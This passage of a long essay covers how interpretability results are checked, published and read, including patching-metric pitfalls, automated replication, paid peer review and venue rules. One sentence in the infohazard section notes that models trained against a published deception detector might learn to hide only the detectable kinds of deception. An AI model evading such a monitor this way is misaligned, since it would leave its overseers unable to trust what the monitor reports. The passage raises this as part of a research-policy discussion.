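The rule can still reward people for adding names. Shah uses a standard model of how credit is divided, in which the first of nine authors gets about 35% of the credit for a paper. A person would get 2 units of credit for two solo papers, but about 3.2 in total for nine papers that each list eight nominal co-authors. Shah shows that setting p to 1 would remove this advantage, but then a person who always wrote in groups of nine could submit only five papers a year. TMLR chose to be more generous to large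 teams, and relies on its authorship policy to discourage abuse. Everyone listed on a paper must have made a substantial intellectual contribution, helped to write or revise it, and taken full responsibility for its content.

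## What checking finds wrong in published interpretability results

An author can take full responsibility for a paper and still be wrong about what a network is doing. Referees may also miss the mistake, because they usually judge a paper by reading it, and reading doesn't reveal many of the mistakes in interpretability. Other researchers have found some of these mistakes by rerunning the code or retraining the networks.

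### Why the text is not enough

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists errors that recur across the field. Researchers demonstrate a method only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. They propose an explanation that fits their own data but fails on a broader set. Some never test their method on a random network, where it should find nothing.

A referee can spot a missing control because the paper doesn't describe one, but hand-picked examples are harder to catch. Twenty convincing examples look the same whether the researchers examined only those twenty or chose them from two thousand.

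Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, called feature absorption. Suppose a feature seems to represent words that begin with S. It may fail to activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. Researchers who look only at text that activates the first feature will miss this, and so will their referees. Lan and colleagues also cite work by Méloux and others suggesting that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. If so, even complete and honest evidence may not single out one explanation.

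Activation patching, a standard causal test, shows how much can depend on a choice that takes up one line of a paper. Researchers start with a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and a corrupted one, such as "The capital of Italy is". They run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but this time they overwrite the activation of one component, k, with its value from the clean run. If the model moves towards "Paris", they conclude that k helps to produce that answer. The score is:

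score(k) = F(corrupted run with k patched) − F(corrupted run)

F is a metric that the researchers choose. Two common choices are the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and the probability of the right answer. Here are some invented logits for a model that considers only three words:

| Run on the corrupted prompt | Paris | Rome | London | Paris minus Rome | Probability of Paris |
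|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2 | 6 | 5 | −4 | 1.3% |
| Head A patched | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Head B patched | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 42.2% |

Head A scores 5 on logit difference and head B scores 4, so A looks more important. But patching A raises the probability of Paris by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 41 for B. The rankings differ because patching A only removes evidence for Rome, which mostly raises the probability of London, while patching B adds evidence for Paris. Two papers that each reported a different one of these metrics would therefore name different heads as more important, even if all their numbers were correct.

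The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Suppose head C responds to the question being about a capital. Both prompts ask about a capital, so C has the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing and gives it a score of zero. If the researchers had used "The currency of France is" as the corrupted prompt, C could have scored highly, and a head that responds only to the country would have scored zero. Lan and colleagues recommend testing several kinds of prompt and reporting how much the results vary.

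Some ways of corrupting a prompt also push the model into states it would never reach on ordinary text, which can produce meaningless high scores. A circuit of high-scoring parts may still contain parts it doesn't need. To check, researchers have to remove each part in turn and see whether the circuit then matches the model less well. A referee can ask for all of these checks, but only if they suspect that the result might change.

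### Two accepted explanations of one mechanism

The best-documented case of conflicting results concerns small networks that learn to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as doing b and then a. There are only 14,400 pairs, so anyone can check the network's answers, but it is hard to explain how the network computes them.

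Bilal Chughtai and colleagues gave one explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). It extended the grokking paper's account, in which a network adds numbers by rotation, to other groups. Mathematicians can represent every element of a group by a matrix ρ, chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Rotations are a simple example. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network converts both inputs into such matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

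tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, and the trace is as large as it can be.

A year later, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that networks trained on the same kind of task instead sort rearrangements into overlapping families called cosets. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move the first card to the fourth position. If b is in that family and a is in the family that moves the fourth card to the second position, then ab moves the first card to the second position. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer without any matrices. ICML accepted both this paper and the earlier one.

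Each team had real evidence. But a pattern that depends only on a coset can also be written using the entries of a few of the matrices, so traces of those matrices in the weights fit either account.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both teams' observations. They call it a ρ-set, which is a collection of vectors that the matrices only swap among themselves. For five cards, the collection can be five vectors, one per position. Every rearrangement has a matrix that shuffles these vectors, and the rearrangements that carry the first vector to the fourth are exactly the coset in the example above. Chughtai's team was right that the network uses matrix representations, and Stander's team was right about the cosets, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine the two inputs.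 Jacob Drori, a co-author of the third paper, supplied part of the answer by noticing that two of the vectors in the neurons' weights vary independently, so the formula has to sum over every pair.

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare a third explanation, their own, with the first two. They turned their explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, and required the proof to take less computation than testing all 14,400 pairs. A vague or mistaken explanation gives a worthless guarantee, such as "at least 0%". Theirs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they had trained on the five-card group, in roughly a third of the time that testing every pair took. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

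Lan and colleagues present this as the paper that reconciled the other two, which overstates it a little, because more than half of the networks did not get the 95% guarantee. The method would also be hard to apply to a language model, since nobody can list all of its possible inputs. Still, the method is a much stronger test than a referee's opinion. The third paper also went through peer review, and its acknowledgements thank the anonymous reviewers for suggestions that improved its clarity, but the discovery came from people who retrained the networks and studied their weights.

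### Running the code

Most referees don't have time for that kind of checking, and many don't run the paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents to do the checking for referees. They chose mechanistic interpretability as the test field because its claims are usually about specific mechanisms, so a checker can test them by rerunning the experiment.

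The system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It takes a paper or report with its code and data, and works through a checklist of pass-or-fail questions about coherence and reproducibility. The coherence questions include whether the results support the conclusions and whether the effects are large enough to matter. To test reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiment without access to the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers, and another compares its results with the originals. A further agent tries to apply the finding to a new model or new data. The researchers ran the whole evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time.

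They applied it to 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of these, of which ten replicated known results and ten addressed open questions, such as which circuit detects sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were code repositories that people wrote to accompany papers. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. On average, projects failed 60% of the checks on whether the code ran and did what it should, and 27.3% of the checks on consistency.

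Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so these are not failure rates for published papers. The scoring was also strict, since an item had to pass three runs. If each run wrongly fails a sound item 10% of the time, the item will fail overall about 27% of the time. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and a patient person could fix them in an afternoon. Human-written repositories had problems of this kind too.

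Other failures were more worrying. In one project, an agent had looked for the circuit that lets a model predict several tokens in a row, and reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence that it had found the right one. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The higher number is better for the claim, but the gap appeared in all three runs because the original agent had calculated the correlation on only a subset of its examples. In some other projects, the authors' criteria for selecting data became apparent only when MechEvalAgent tried to repeat the work. In others, a validation step checked whether an answer was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task. A referee would have needed the code to find either problem.

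Three of the paper's authors also evaluated the projects by hand with the same checklist, one person per project, and took 2.2 hours each on average. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the humans had missed. If all of these were real, there were 138 problems, of which the humans missed 37% and the system 14%. The evidence that they were real comes from the same authors, who rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5. Ratings from an outside panel would have been more convincing.

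Bai and colleagues then tested versions of the system that couldn't run code. One could still read the code, and another saw only the written report. Agreement with the human judges fell from above 80% to about 45%, while guessing would give about 50% on pass-or-fail questions. Part of the drop came from the system answering "fail" when it couldn't check something, and the experiment tested an AI reader rather than a human one, so it doesn't show that ordinary referees do no better than chance. It does suggest that adding more AI reviewers who only read the paper won't solve the problem.

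Before submitting a paper, the easiest precaution an author can take is to give the repository to someone who has never seen it. An author can also use a program for this, such as MechEvalAgent, whose code is public.

### Replication projects

Code can run without errors and still carry out a bad experiment. To catch this, somebody has to replicate the result with new prompts, a new model or a different analysis. A few groups want to make such replication routine. Lan and colleagues mention one of them, Second Look Research, which aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place, but they give no results from it.

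*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* announced funding applications for a dedicated replication team, after more than 50 hours of conversations with researchers. It states that nobody had systematically checked empirical papers on AI safety. Researchers seemed to agree that some of this work was false or misleading, but to disagree about which papers were.

*Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* proposes keeping replications up to date by rerunning several chosen experiments whenever a company releases a new model. A trusted undergraduate would do this overnight, at a cost of $0 to $5,000 per paper. Once a replication exists, adding another model should take a single command. This would work better for experiments on behaviour than for interpretability, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of most leading models.

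It isn't clear what such projects would find. In *zroe1's Shortform* on LessWrong, zroe1 asked for help replicating safety papers. One reader, who tries to set up the code for almost any paper that links to it and writes to the authors when it fails, replied that no particular pattern stood out. That is one person's impression, but it casts some doubt on the idea that a short checklist could catch most problems. For now, we can learn more about particular claims from individual replications, such as Nanda's mixed results with the Jacobian lens, than from any of these plans.

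### A platform for continuous review

Much of the useful criticism of interpretability papers is in Discord servers, social media threads and private messages. Lan and colleagues argue that most researchers never see it and some of it disappears when someone deletes a thread. They want a public platform where anyone can attach a failed replication, a small counterexample or a partial result to an existing paper at any time, and others can build on it. They compare it to LessWrong with extra features.

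Users of the platform would also turn recurring criticisms into shared guidelines that anyone could propose to revise, much as people edit Wikipedia. The platform would record what each claim depends on. If a paper's main conclusion depended on one patching experiment, and someone showed that a different corrupted prompt reversed the result, readers could see which later claims were now in doubt, which neither a journal's correction notice nor a comment under a forum post shows.

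Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields, such as MIAME, a standard that lists what biologists must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. They warn against treating guidelines as proof of quality, since a study can satisfy a checklist and still be wrong. Their guidelines would set minimum requirements and leave everything else to authors.

The proposal looks strongest in the patching example. A guideline to use two metrics and several kinds of prompt is easy to follow, and a referee from outside the field could check whether a paper had followed it. The proposal would have helped less in the group-operations case. A shared page could have put the two explanations side by side soon after the second one appeared, and perhaps led someone to work on the puzzle sooner. But solving it required new mathematics, which a publishing platform can't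 supply.

The platform's weakest point is that it needs people to run the code and cannot make anyone do so. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much less useful without active participation, and call on the community to take part. Even Google DeepMind's posts on LessWrong sometimes draw only a single comment. A new site would start with fewer readers than LessWrong and would ask them for replications, which take far longer to produce than comments.

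### Paying reviewers

The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment research, tries to secure the labour that reviewing takes by paying for it. Its founders think every existing kind of venue wastes expert attention or fails to attract it. In their view, traditional journals are slow and expensive, and their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster, but draw on a limited pool of rushed, weakly motivated reviewers and favour short-term capability gains over understanding. Workshops filter submissions poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't help authors' careers. Forum posts and preprints spread quickly, but only the most popular get deep expert review.

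The founders have a reason to find fault with their competitors, and some of their criticism is too harsh. TMLR doesn't ask for gains in capability, and the chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop read hundreds of abstracts themselves. The founders' point about forums is harder to dispute.

The journal's organisers had their own problems with review when they ran its predecessor, the Proceedings of ILIAD (2025), a publication attached to a series of alignment conferences. The first issue of the Proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months to appear, which the organisers called silly. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

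For the second issue, from the 2025 conference ODYSSEY, they offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300, the cost came to:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper

The organisers had not yet issued the payments when they published this figure. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the initial speed was due to the money rather than the conference deadline, so the trial is weak evidence that paying reviewers works.

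The journal plans to pay more, around $3,000 per paper. Under one draft schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. A review of a four-page negative result would earn only $180 before bonuses, even though checking the code might take just as long. The founders defend paying by the page by saying that long papers take more effort to review. They also compare the total with the $50,000 to $200,000 they say a typical American research paper costs to produce.

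The reviewer abstract is probably the more important idea. A conference tells readers only that it accepted a paper, or leaves them to read a long exchange between authors and referees. According to one paper's abstract at ODYSSEY, general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a model is large enough. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, told readers that the paper describes an ideal allocation of a model's capacity, leaves out learning altogether, and doesn't explain why the jump occurs. Another reviewer called a result about random networks a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known work. The organisers had expected authors to dispute these summaries, but very few did.

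A summary like this could have shown readers of the second group-operations paper exactly where it conflicted with the first. It could also make clear that a ranking of attention heads holds for only one metric. But authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing and the reviewer's objection stays private.

Under the rules that the Alignment Journal announced in September 2026, reviewers should consider how easily others could reproduce a result, and state in the reviewer abstract if the authors have not shared their code or data. The rules don't require anyone to run the code, which seems a missed opportunity, since Bai and colleagues' human judges needed 2.2 hours per project and $600 would comfortably cover that time.

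The Alignment Journal plans to use AI to look for mistakes that an editor can verify before a paper goes to reviewers. Its post on adapting to AI discusses a trial at the AAAI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review for less than $1 per paper. In a survey, participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest gaps in finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught something that people would struggle to catch, and about 49% said it had missed something that people would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. These are opinions about the reviews, and nobody reran the papers' experiments to check which errors were real.

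The journal's scope is a more basic obstacle for most interpretability authors. Its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They will reject without review any interpretability paper that only reports findings about a model, unless it makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Most results in this field are findings of that kind. Wu and colleagues' paper, with its compact proofs, might qualify, but a careful patching study of one language model almost certainly would not. An organiser of the Proceedings of ILIAD had already told a prospective author that good journals exist for almost all interpretability, and that the Proceedings generally avoided such topics.

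Authors who can refute a published result have a better chance of publication, because the journal asks for refutations, counterexamples and other negative results. They must first post the paper on arXiv or a similar server under their own names. Publication in the journal is archival.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that the journal was open for submissions. Its homepage then listed four papers under review and invited readers to volunteer as reviewers. Two had no reviewers yet, and none of the four reported an experiment on a model's internals.

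## Who reads each venue

University researchers who study language models say that alignment researchers often don't know the academic literature, a complaint that mirrors the one the Alignment Journal's founders make about referees. The university and alignment researchers were trying to explain the same models, but they published in different places and missed much of each other's work.

### How one subject got two literatures

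Saphra and Wiegreffe date the older group to about 2016, when natural language processing (NLP) researchers began to publish detailed studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. The BlackboxNLP workshop first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track, so people who had struggled to find an audience could expect reviewers who knew the subject.

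The newer group started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits thread in 2020 to distinguish its work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's answer. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps, and explaining a vision network through its own parts was a new idea. In 2021 the thread's researchers, some of them by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where NLP researchers had been doing much the same work for years.

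Many of the people who followed them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They often joined because of the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely used arXiv. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have taken those researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

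Activation patching is a causal test that compares a clean and a corrupted prompt. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited it to a model-editing paper from the same year, but two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Tutorials often began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them had no reason to look for older work.

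In 2023 alignment researchers began to publish at academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

We can't tell from a collection of angry posts how much work people repeated. Belinkov was also criticising a paper, not a forum post. If the criticism was fair, the paper's authors had adopted the academic format without reading enough of the academic literature.

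NLP researchers might also miss a result published at a machine-learning conference. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), a study of citations from 2015 to 2024, found that NLP, machine-learning and vision researchers each cited their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by choosing papers at random. NLP was relatively isolated from the other two. An author who wants NLP researchers to notice a result therefore has a reason to send it to an ACL venue, even if ICML is more famous.

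### How far the two groups have merged

By November 2026, members of both groups were writing together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey whose authors include Saphra and a researcher with a post at Anthropic, describes scattered communities that increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". It gives newcomers the history that older tutorials left out, tracing sparse autoencoders back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s and comparing the search for circuits to attempts in the same decade to extract simple automata from recurrent networks.

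Conference programmes show the change as well. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from the main-track papers of ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 count was still only about 0.5% of the roughly 19,800 papers the five conferences accepted that year. They think the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but their method for spotting rising topics isn't very reliable. In a test on older data, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged took off, and it missed "interpretability", which grew more than fourfold.

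Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked more broadly at papers on any kind of interpretability or explainability. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to read each paper and classify it by whether it was mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

| Conference | Share of these papers that were mainly mechanistic |
|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 8% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 20% |
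| ICML 2024 | 17% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 23% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30% |
| CVPR 2025 | 8% |
| ACL 2025 | 27% |

The percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of Gemini's answers, across all their questions, and agreed with 88% of them. Even so, ACL's figure is surprising. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic researchers had begun to use general machine-learning conferences but still avoided the specialised NLP tracks, partly because of an ACL preprint policy that the association has since changed. A year later, more than a quarter of ACL's papers on the subject used the mechanistic approach, or at least the term "mechanistic".

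Some of the jump from 13 papers to 100, and perhaps most of it, is probably relabelling. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers who adopted the label "mechanistic" because work that carried it was attracting students, funding and public attention. Researchers who would have called a paper "analysis" in 2019 might call it "mechanistic" in 2025. The shared label still helps readers, because one search now finds work by these researchers and by those who used the label first.

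Both counts end in 2025. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that interest kept growing, although language models may have written many of them.

### Krueger, Manheim and Byrnes

In 2023, forum users argued about academic legibility, meaning how easily researchers outside the alignment community can find, understand, cite and credit work. David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, started the argument with a post recounting his conversations with alignment researchers outside universities, who saw no need to write papers because they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to. Krueger answered that they were forgetting the people they didn't know. Someone with exactly the right expertise might never see a forum post, he argued, and machine-learning researchers were beginning to take AI risks more seriously.

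The researchers then said they had no time or energy for it, and Krueger concluded that funders should insist on legible results. Krueger also suspected, in a remark labelled cynical in the post, that staying out of academic venues protects researchers from competition. On this view, interested people have to ask the researchers about the work, and nobody with more experience criticises it or does it better. One reader objected that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, and that people avoid academic publishing because it is boring and frustrating. Krueger replied that the protection exists even if nobody intends it.

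David Manheim, who had experience turning forum posts into papers, thought researchers were wrong to consider only whether a paper was worth their own trouble. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who decide this way will write too few papers. Manheim also warned that researchers can easily mistake repetition for progress. A referee might quickly point out that somebody had already done the work, or that the author hadn't thought it through.

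Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, disagreed. Byrnes argued that getting results into machine-learning conferences would halve the amount of research some people did and shared with other alignment researchers, and that the amount would fall further if they started choosing projects to suit conferences. Alignment researchers in computer science departments were already explaining the ideas to their colleagues. Others could write a post without alignment jargon, which takes far less time than a paper and, in Byrnes's view, is about as likely to find readers, since many conference papers have hardly any.

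Byrnes had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, but knew many neuroscientists who were familiar with the ideas. Byrnes reached them by writing posts for them, asking for comments on drafts and emailing questions about their papers. One author said Byrnes might be the first person other than close collaborators and referees to read the paper in detail.

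This is a good argument for writing to people, but Manheim pointed out that few researchers do it as energetically as Byrnes. Byrnes also has a PhD, and Manheim thought that junior people without a formal record would find it harder to be taken seriously. The example is also a poor guide for interpretability, because Byrnes had nothing to say that would suit a machine-learning conference, whereas a study of attention heads clearly would suit one.

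Manheim and Byrnes disagreed less about arXiv. Manheim recommended posting there as a first step because it brings many of the benefits of a paper without the delays of review, and Byrnes thought it was sometimes a great choice.

### What academics see

Researchers have to judge for themselves how many hours of research a new reader is worth. Everyone in the 2023 exchange relied on personal experience to say whether academics find forum posts, although that is a question of fact.

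Krueger was right about people who search systematically. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, included only peer-reviewed work, so it left out arXiv preprints and posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, however good they were. The paper acknowledges this omission and describes the two forums as central for some communities.

Scopus, a large index of academic publications, missed much of the work on mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched it for "mechanistic interpretability" and found nine publications for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The authors concluded that interest in the subject was limited because it demands so much expertise and effort. But the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop alone received 143 submissions in 2024.

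*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the free index OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers but omits those that companies publish on their own websites, so the study had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research separately. A lab may therefore look less productive than it is to anyone who relies on OpenAlex, unless it also posts its web articles to arXiv.

Academics find and cite forum posts even when they aren't doing a systematic search. In an ICML paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the Google DeepMind team's LessWrong post on sparse autoencoders as evidence that explanation methods have had little practical impact. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens. Both posts are unusually well known, though.

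A citation also doesn't guarantee credit. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites a post about two kinds of misalignment, but its reference list gives the author as "Alignment Forum" instead of naming whoever wrote it. The LessWrong post *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum* reported that the sites offered no easy way to cite their content in academic papers. An author can partly solve this by putting a full name and a suggested citation at the end of a post.

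Blogs do better in some other fields. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) reported that scholarly publications were increasingly citing posts on the London School of Economics' blogs. The most-cited blog was about the impact of research, perhaps because people who write about that subject are unusually willing to cite a blog. Interpretability researchers may be as willing, since much of their own literature began as web pages.

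Byrnes expected good ideas to reach the wider field through the few people who belong to both communities. Some evidence comes from a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap!* examined 6,442 conference papers and found that about 5% of them accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. If alignment forums and machine-learning conferences have a similar pattern, Byrnes was right that a few people carry most of the ideas across, and a post that none of them reads is unlikely to reach the wider field.

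Readers who do arrive can struggle with the jargon. One commenter, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning, found LessWrong research even harder to understand than academic papers and had heard the same from colleagues. Another had shown posts to machine-learning researchers, some of whom assumed that an unknown author was unknown for a reason. Others couldn't connect the claims to any code or mathematics, so they couldn't even say that the claims were wrong. These are only two people's reports, but the problem is easy to address because interpretability posts usually have code and numbers behind them, and authors can put both near the top.

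Manheim's claim that review exposes duplicated work depends on who the reviewers are. In 2022, an ACL referee would have had a good chance of recognising activation patching, but a referee at a general machine-learning conference might not have, because that field rarely cites ACL papers. Forum readers can also spot duplicated work, as one did with the logit lens, but only after the post is public. Whichever venue they choose, authors can ask someone from the other community to check a draft for repeated work.

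It is harder to know what safety researchers at AI companies read. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts on LessWrong and answers comments there, so some of its members use the site. But this doesn't show how many of their colleagues do, or whether those colleagues would miss a good paper that nobody had posted there.

### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

In the autumn of 2023, two teams published similar results less than three weeks apart. One was Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and the other was Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Both teams trained sparse autoencoders on language models and reported that the resulting features were easier to interpret than individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

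| | Cunningham's team | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|
| First public version | September 15, 2023, on arXiv | October 4, 2023, on the company's website |
| Listed authors | 5 | 24 |
| Models studied | Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | A transformer with one layer |
| Peer review | A NeurIPS workshop, then ICLR 2024 | None |
| Post on the Alignment Forum | Yes | Yes |

Cunningham's team published first, on arXiv, used larger models and passed peer review, but some later papers give Anthropic more credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both papers when they introduce sparse autoencoders, then say that Anthropic's results inspired a flurry of further work, and list 11 examples. Barez and colleagues also cite both. A peer-reviewed paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, most of whom come from universities and company research groups outside the alignment community, mentions sparse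 autoencoders in its introduction and cites only Anthropic's web page.

Three citing papers are a very small sample, but totals from a citation database would not be much more reliable. ICLR's proceedings list the same five people in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so a database may split the paper's citations between two entries. A database that ignores company websites would also undercount citations to Anthropic's work.

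The papers also differed in more than venue. Anthropic was already well known, and its article let readers browse the features. The company announced Bricken and colleagues' work on its main website the next day, and a post on a popular blog, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, explained it to people with no background in the subject. Such publicity seems to matter. In a comparison of more than 8,000 AI papers, those that influential accounts had shared on Twitter had median citation counts two to three times as high as those of similar papers from the same venues and years. The accounts may just have been good at picking papers, so the tweets may not have caused the extra citations.

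Cunningham and colleagues presented a poster at the NeurIPS workshop and also summarized their main results for alignment readers in a forum post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. The comparison is between a small team that used nearly every kind of venue and a famous company that used its own.

This example shows that academics will cite an article on a company's website when the company is Anthropic. The same article on a doctoral student's website would most likely have received few citations, though this example can't establish that.

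Peer review still gave Cunningham's team one visible benefit. In their survey, Barez and colleagues print citations of formally published work in orange and all others in green, and advise readers to interpret green sources with appropriate caution. By that rule, the ICLR paper is orange and Anthropic's article is green. They add that green sources aren't necessarily lower quality, since some may have had substantial internal review.

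### When an author wants fewer readers

Krueger, Manheim and Byrnes assumed that more readers would be better, other things being equal. In the same year, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether some interpretability findings should have fewer readers. Understanding how a network works can make it easier to improve, and most machine-learning researchers are paid to improve networks rather than to make them safe. A finding that reaches all of them might advance AI capabilities more than it helps alignment.

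Hobbhahn and Chan had one good example of interpretability research advancing capabilities. Two papers on improving models had named Anthropic's study of induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed it. Beyond that, Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities, which had mostly come from broad insights plus trial and error. This record didn't reassure them. A few discoveries have most of the impact, so an author who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one, which can't be taken back afterward.

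They also worried that if researchers publish a tool that detects when a model is deceiving people, companies might train their models against it. The models would then learn to avoid the kinds of deception the tool detects but might keep the others.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought most work should be public, because alignment needs many people and because authors take more care over results that others will see. They suggested matching the audience to the risk. In their view, a researcher who has found another circuit can publish it anywhere, but someone with a fundamental insight into how networks work should first send a private document to a few trusted people, and only then consider the forum, arXiv or a conference, in order of increasing readership.

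Nanda replied that the choice of project matters more than the choice of venue, because work that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing when the researcher could work on something more clearly useful. Nanda also thought that newcomers worry far too much about publishing something harmful, since an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to advance capabilities by accident. Stephen Casper, another researcher, pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable often make them perform slightly worse.

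Others thought the danger would grow as the field improved. One contributor, identified only as Lucius, argued that interpretability had been harmless because it was still so bad. Lucius said real success would mean understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and anyone who could do that could probably build a much better one. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members would share results freely with each other, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

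The best reply to Soares came from a commenter who quoted another forum user's comparison with cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. If interpretability depends more on good software than on a single brilliant idea, keeping it within a closed group would badly slow its progress. Other commenters added that the field was tiny compared with capabilities research, so each published result should help interpretability proportionally more.

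This debate changes nothing for most authors, because they have found another circuit or a flaw in a method. The few with a more worrying result can't keep it from spreading by choosing the forum over a conference. LessWrong is public, and the induction heads study that influenced those two capabilities papers was on a company's website. Nanda's post on grokking spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Only private circulation does much to limit who sees a result, but it also excludes the strangers most likely to notice errors in it.

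## Publishing one result in several places

No single venue reaches everyone who might use or correct an interpretability result. An author can publish the same finding as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, as long as the order follows each venue's rules.

### What the rules allow

The main restriction is on sending the same paper to two archival venues at once, known as double submission. Referees are scarce and mostly unpaid, so conferences don't want two sets of them reviewing a paper that only one venue can publish. Forum posts, arXiv preprints and non-archival workshop papers don't count as archival, so an author who has used all three can still submit to a main track.

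| Combination | Allowed? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, then arXiv | Yes | Moderators may reject a paper that still reads like a post |
| arXiv before or during anonymous review | Yes, at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in recent years | Reviewers may learn who wrote the paper |
| Non-archival workshop and main track together | Usually | A few workshops exclude papers under review elsewhere |
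| Archival workshop, then main track | Not for the same paper | The workshop paper already counts as published |
| Two main tracks, or a main track and TMLR, together | No | Both venues may reject the paper |
| TMLR, then a conference poster | Yes, with certain TMLR certifications | Most TMLR papers don't earn one |

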